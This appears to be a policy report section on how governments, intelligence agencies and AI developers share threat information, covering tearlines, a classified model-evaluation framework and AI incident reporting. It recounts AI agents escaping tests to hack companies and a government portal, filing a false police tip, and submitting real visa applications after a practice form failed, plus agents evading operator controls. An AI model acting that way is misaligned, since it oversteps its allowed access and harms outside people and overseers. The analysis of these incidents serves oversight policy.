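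In the August 2026 campaign against print-management software, AI agents broke into the first victim in under four hours. An urgent tearline, the part of a classified report written for wider release, may take six times as long to issue, and people then still need to forward and read it.

The delay matters more when the information goes stale quickly. If information loses half its value every *h* hours, a delay of *d* hours leaves 2^(−*d*/*h*) of its original value. The table assumes a half-life of six hours for a server address, because an AI framework can easily move to a new server, and 30 days for a description of the attackers' method.

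| Delay before release | Value left in a server address | Value left in a description of the method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 24 hours | 6% | 98% |
| 7 days | Almost nothing | 85% |

The half-lives are invented, but there would still be a gap between the two columns under quite different assumptions. Human reviewers are fast enough for methods and plans, which are also the hardest to rewrite without exposing a source. They are far too slow for addresses, so agencies would have to decide in advance which addresses a machine may release without human approval.

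ODNI's 2012 directive already called for machine-readable markings so that software could pass tearlines from classified networks to less classified ones. The intelligence agencies have had a tool for sharing indicators at the Top Secret level since 2017, and an unclassified version since 2020, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023). With systems in place at both levels, the difficult part is designing a release rule that attackers can't exploit.

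If the software released addresses that only the intelligence agencies had seen, the hacking group could find out which of its chat channels the NSA was reading. It could mention a different unused server in each channel and wait for one of the addresses to appear on an American block list. It would be safer to release an address only after somebody outside the agencies had also seen it, for example in a victim's log. The group then couldn't tell whether the NSA or the victim had reported it. The software should pass on only fixed fields, such as the address and an expiry date, because a free-text comment might reveal the source.

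In the water example, this rule would release nothing before Thursday. Once one of the servers appeared in the first utility's log, the other utilities could block it within minutes, which would work well if the framework attacked them one after another. If it attacked all thirty at once, the addresses would arrive too late for everybody, and only Tuesday's tearline would have helped. Automatic release is therefore useful only as a supplement to early warnings that people write.

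An AI model could draft those warnings in seconds for a reviewer to check, but it shouldn't approve them by itself. A detail that looks harmless may be dangerous to release because only two people in the hacking group knew it, and the model can't recognise that danger unless the NSA has told it who knew what. The hackers could also hide instructions in their messages, which the model has to read.

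When the NSA first gets access to the channel, it could save even more time later by agreeing with CISA on what kinds of facts it would release, how it would word them, and what other source could plausibly explain them. On the Monday of the water report, an officer would then only need to fill in a prepared text instead of starting a negotiation.

Much of the information defenders needed in the autumn of 2026 didn't have to go through classified channels. The 8,427 ARTEX control panels counted between June and late November were visible on the open internet, so a security company or an ISAC could have sent out the whole list the same day without putting an intelligence source at risk. Analysts would have needed about 47 weeks to review that many indicators by hand at the 2014 pace of ECS, which was no more than 180 a week. If agencies kept such material out of the classified channels, their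 reviewers would have more time for reports like the one about the pumps.

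## What AI developers and governments need to tell each other

AI developers need the same warnings as other companies, because spies and criminals want to steal their models. Developers also have information that governments can't easily get elsewhere, since anyone who attacks with a commercial model sends every request through the developer's servers.

### What each side can see

In an earlier example, a developer noticed that one account had spent the night using the developer's model to probe the upload servers of 300 clinics. The developer can read the requests, the scripts the model wrote and the account's payment details, but it can't tell whether the account holder is a student or a foreign intelligence officer, or whether the scripts got into any of the servers. The FBI may have a complaint from one clinic and extensive information about the account holder. But if it doesn't know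 that the attacker used an AI model, it has no reason to contact the developer.

| | What AI developers see | What governments see |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Requests, scripts and accounts on their own service | Attackers' identities and plans, and break-ins that victims report |
| Ways past safeguards | Jailbreaks that people try on their models | Jailbreaks that criminals trade or foreign services use |
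| Capabilities | Their own tests, including on unreleased models | Classified tests |
| Agents that go astray | Logs of what the agent did | Complaints from whoever it affected |
| Theft of models | Odd activity on their own networks | Foreign services' plans |

Developers also lack each other's information. An attacker can use one company's model to scan clinics' networks and another's to write the exploit, so neither company sees the whole attack.

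The last row of the table is now a government responsibility, because a June 2026 presidential memo told agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). If an agency learns that a foreign service has recruited a data-centre technician, it can't do much about it without telling the developer whose models run there.

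### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and the president's science and technology assistant.

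For a developer that chooses to take part, the White House order sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
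4. The developer releases the model more widely. The order rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence.

The 30 days run before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait a good deal longer.

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Even the companies at the August meeting rely partly on memory, because officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final text.

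Most of what is known comes from people those companies briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that a covered model has to be closed, state of the art and a national security risk, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it. A month later, a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026).

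Secrecy makes sense for the test questions but is much harder to defend for the list of conditions or the rules for choosing partners. A hospital association that wants early access can't find out whether it qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which wouldn't reveal anything about the tests.

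One problem, according to the same proposal, is that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money, so they could catch technical errors. They would be less useful against a conflict of interest, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them.

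### Acting on a test result the developer can't fully see

The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn a lot or only that its model is covered. The NSA has good reasons to hold back the test tasks. If a task copies a real military network, anyone who reads it learns about that network. A developer could also train its next model on the tasks, perhaps by accident, and the test would no longer measure that model's abilities.

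But the verdict "covered" alone is nearly useless to the engineers who build safeguards. Suppose a model did unremarkably in tests on browsers and payment programs but took over a simulated waterworks. A developer that knew only the verdict might make the model refuse all hacking requests, and the regional bank could no longer use it to check its own payment program. If the developer knew that the concern was industrial controllers, it could restrict only those requests, and the bank could keep using the model.

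Cleared employees could read the full result but couldn't explain it to uncleared colleagues, who may include the person best able to fix the safeguard. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who normally can't get an American clearance.

One way around this is to write an unclassified version of each secret task, much as a tearline gives the releasable part of a secret report. The unclassified version of the waterworks task might use a controller anyone can buy, with a flaw that is already public. Engineers of any nationality could test their safeguards against it, and the NSA would then check the result on the secret version. The NSA could test whether the unclassified tasks are good substitutes by running older models on both versions and comparing the scores.

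Developers shouldn't get unlimited tries at the secret version of the test. If a useless safeguard has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits ten of them has a 40% chance that at least one passes. Requiring each safeguard to pass twice in a row would cut that to about 2.5%.

Thirty days is also short for testing, fixing and testing again. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, quote their colleague Theo Bearman, who noted that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. The order doesn't require companies to act on the findings, and Bearman wanted the framework to set out what they are expected to do about them before they release a model more widely.

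### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that is very critical of the administration, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the public lost access to them. Brennan Center (2026) described the same measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both descriptions could be right if Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, since its only safe way to comply would then have been to shut the models off for everyone.

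A ban on access by foreigners can also apply to a developer's own staff, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. In the worst case, some of the researchers who could repair the model lose access to it.

Forlini reports that the government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before the company made them available again. So the two sides could exchange enough information to solve the problem, but they did it after customers had lost access to the models. The events in June are a poor test of the section 3 framework, which wasn't due for another seven weeks, but they are better evidence of why one is needed. With a working review, officials could have raised the problem before Anthropic released the models, and the launch might have slipped by a few weeks.

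Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for this. It launched the model widely on 9 July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the voluntary framework is now effectively a licensing system. The GPT-5.6 launch is good evidence that the government can delay a release by asking, but OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less clear. The company may have feared similar controls or thought a limited start was sensible.

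Developers have learned that officials who see a worrying result may take the product off the market. That gives them a reason to report such results late or to word them very carefully. The administration could ease this fear by publishing its grounds for restricting a model and the steps for lifting the restriction.

### The channels in use by December 2026

Developers disclose some misuse in public threat reports. In November 2025, Anthropic described how Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It closed the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. Some security researchers complained that the report contained no threat indicators they could use. Attackers read these reports too, so developers have to share much of the useful detail privately. Anthropic has promised to notify officials when it sees patterns of misuse. This is welcome,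 but the promise covers only one company, which decides for itself what counts as a pattern.

Testing agreements let AI developers and governments share information with each other. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have given early access to models to the US government's AI testing institute at NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's AISI has its own arrangements with the main developers. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It probably helped that CAISI could describe the flaws in full to engineers without requiring them to have security clearances.

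In July 2025 the White House also proposed an AI-ISAC, through which the Department of Homeland Security would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It is unclear how far the proposal has progressed, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention it.

Three announcements followed in less than three weeks. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that promises four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of the four layers includes reporting to the government.

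On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is to consult groups ranging from infrastructure operators and AI companies to religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen". The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

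The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains its central term, "control incident", as a significant, uninstructed action by which an agent gets around its operator's controls, whether or not it harms anyone outside. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking don't count. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up ways to report them and control incidents to the three agencies.

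CISA therefore still has some role, but its absence from the task force could cause problems. If Michael's system takes reports directly at the Pentagon instead of through the Department of Homeland Security, developers may lose the 2015 sharing law's protection from lawsuits.

At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The group also discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. By early December the government had task force members, voluntary guidance and a promised reporting system, but no federal law clearly required developers to report such incidents.

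### Where the time went in the agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, often weeks or months after they happened.

| Incident | What the agent did | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | Broke in | A month between OpenAI's discovery and its notice to the government |
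| Three companies (Google) | Broke in during an outside laboratory's test | Nearly two months until Google told the public |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Submitted a false tip in July | About two months until Anthropic noticed, then perhaps a week or two to tell the police |
| US visa site (Anthropic) | Filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August | Public disclosure in October |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI finally notified Australia by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Google went public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

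These delays need different remedies. A strict reporting deadline would have helped Australia a great deal but Philadelphia hardly at all, because legal deadlines usually limit only how long a developer takes to report an incident after noticing it. If a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident, cutting the deadline from 15 days to one shortens the total delay from 75 days to 61.

Anthropic needed to find the false police tip sooner. A developer could set an alarm for any test agent that contacts an address outside an approved list, which would probably have caught both the tip and the visa applications within minutes. The visa agent was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form didn't load, it found the real one on a live State Department site and submitted it.

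Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty test environments caused such episodes and that years-old security standards would have prevented them. That seems right about prevention, since an agent with no route to the State Department's site can't file anything there. But it is also useful to know that an agent chose to look for the real form, because customers will run similar agents where nobody can cut off internet access. An incident report should therefore describe both the gap in the test environment's isolation and what the agent did when it found it.

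Existing reporting laws mostly don't cover these incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states use essentially the same narrow definition, and according to Fischer and Presta, no agent breakout has clearly met it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said even the Hugging Face attack did not meet it.

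The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and began an inquiry. The law may not have required a report, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the damage to property may not have been serious enough. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

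GovAI, a think tank, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would close the biggest gap, because the agent incidents of 2026 mostly happened before release. It would also cover models that may reach the section 3 review late or never. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and O'Brien pointed out that developers often use their most capable models internally long before release and may never release some of them.

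### What a working channel would need

No single form or deadline suits everything in the first table. A jailbreak needs secrecy until several developers have fixed it, much like a software flaw, while the owner of a hacked server needs a telephone call today. One workable arrangement would be:

| What someone has learned | Who needs to hear first | How soon | What the first message should contain |
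|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent broke into a system | The system's owner and that country's cyber agency | 24 hours | Times, addresses, and what the agent read or changed |
| A customer is attacking named targets | The targets, CISA and the FBI | Hours | Targets, methods and servers used |
| A jailbreak works on several companies' models | Those companies' security teams | A few days | The method, under an embargo |
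| A secret test found a dangerous skill | The developer's safeguard engineers | Halfway through the 30 days | An unclassified twin of the task |
| A foreign service plans to steal a model | The developer's head of security | Hours | The likely target and route |

The EU's code of practice for AI developers is a reasonable starting point for a common format for reporting agent incidents. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), reports must cover the timeline, the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events and the model's part in it, the root cause, and the corrections. Signatories must file the first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Staged reporting would have addressed OpenAI's reason for waiting, since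 the first report doesn't have to explain everything. Even the two-day deadline is slow, though, if the agent left stolen passwords somewhere public.

Each AI developer and each national cyber agency could publish a contact who answers at night, as large software makers already do for security reports, so that a warning that an AI agent has broken into a government system doesn't go to a public inbox. The national agency could call small victims, such as clinics, so that they don't have to judge whether a stranger claiming to work for an AI company is genuine. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide in advance which events count as incidents, following the example of aviation and nuclear power.

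Most messages between AI developers and governments don't need to be secret, and those about a developer's own agent almost never do. Requiring a clearance to read them should be a last resort, for cases such as a spy inside a data centre. Rosen and O'Brien's institute recommends a reserve of pre-cleared experts the government could call on in an emergency. That would help officials understand what a developer tells them, but it wouldn't help a developer's foreign engineers read classified messages.

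**Limits on punishment.** The task force's leaders warned developers that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would have consequences. The warning may well speed up reports of incidents that would come out anyway, but it could discourage reports of near misses, which nobody outside the company would otherwise discover. As Hoefer points out, a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

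GovAI suggests trial schemes that protect developers who report early and honestly. American aviation has long offered similar protection. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents aren't covered. An AI scheme could copy the 2015 sharing law's limit on what regulators may do with a report. The scheme shouldn't excuse a developer that ignored basic precautions or reported the same failure three times without fixing it.

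**Customers' privacy.** People tell AI models about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. A developer warning CISA about the clinic attacks could send the targets, scripts and servers and leave out the rest of the account's conversations. The FBI should normally need a court order to get those. Requests from agencies to developers may be riskier, because an agency that can ask developers to "look out for" a named person has a new way to watch people. Developers could publish how many such requests they receive and how many they refuse.

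**Allies.** OpenAI's agent hit an Australian government site, so a system that sent reports only to Washington would have missed Australia, the government that most needed to know. In August, allied governments were waiting to see the section 3 rules, and in October it was still unclear whether the framework allows developers to share covered models with them. Britain's AISI has tested Anthropic's models in depth, and an ally that can't get a model until its public release can't warn its own hospitals beforehand. Washington could at least publish a rule that developers may always notify a foreign victim immediately, without first asking whether the model's details are sensitive.

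### Models that nobody is watching

All of this depends on the developer being able to see what its model is doing. With open-weight models, which many attackers used in the autumn of 2026, the developer has no accounts to close or logs to read. The section 3 framework covers only closed models and, according to Axios, expressly doesn't restrict open ones after their release.

Better detection by the big developers could reduce the share of attacks they are able to report to governments. Suppose half of all AI-run attacks use open-weight models and developers catch 60% of the rest, or 30% of the total. If developers raise their catch rate to 90%, but enough attackers switch in response that 80% of attacks use open-weight models, developers catch only 18% of the total. Defenders may still benefit, because open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones, but officials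 could not assume that a fall in reports meant a fall in attacks.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this problem more urgent than agents escaping from laboratories. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers of a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm used openly available models running on local machines and changed its strategy as it spread. Such a worm needs no connection to an AI company, so no developer could report it or switch it off.

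Governments can still learn what open-weight models can do. The NSA, CAISI or a university can download one on the day it comes out and run any tests they like, without asking for 30 days' access or agreeing to anyone's terms. They could send the results straight to software makers and hospitals. But governments can't learn from these tests who is using the model or against whom.

That information has to come from other places. Security companies and ISACs can compare victims' logs and may recognise an agent by patterns in its behaviour, such as the order in which it tries login pages. Many attackers rent the powerful computers that a large model needs, so cloud companies may notice a customer whose machines are connecting to thousands of clinics. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, suggests expanding the clearinghouse into an exchange where model and cloud providers pool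 such signals to find malicious agents and shut them down. An attacker running a model on a few good graphics cards at home would escape the cloud companies' notice too, leaving defenders with only the traces on victims' systems.
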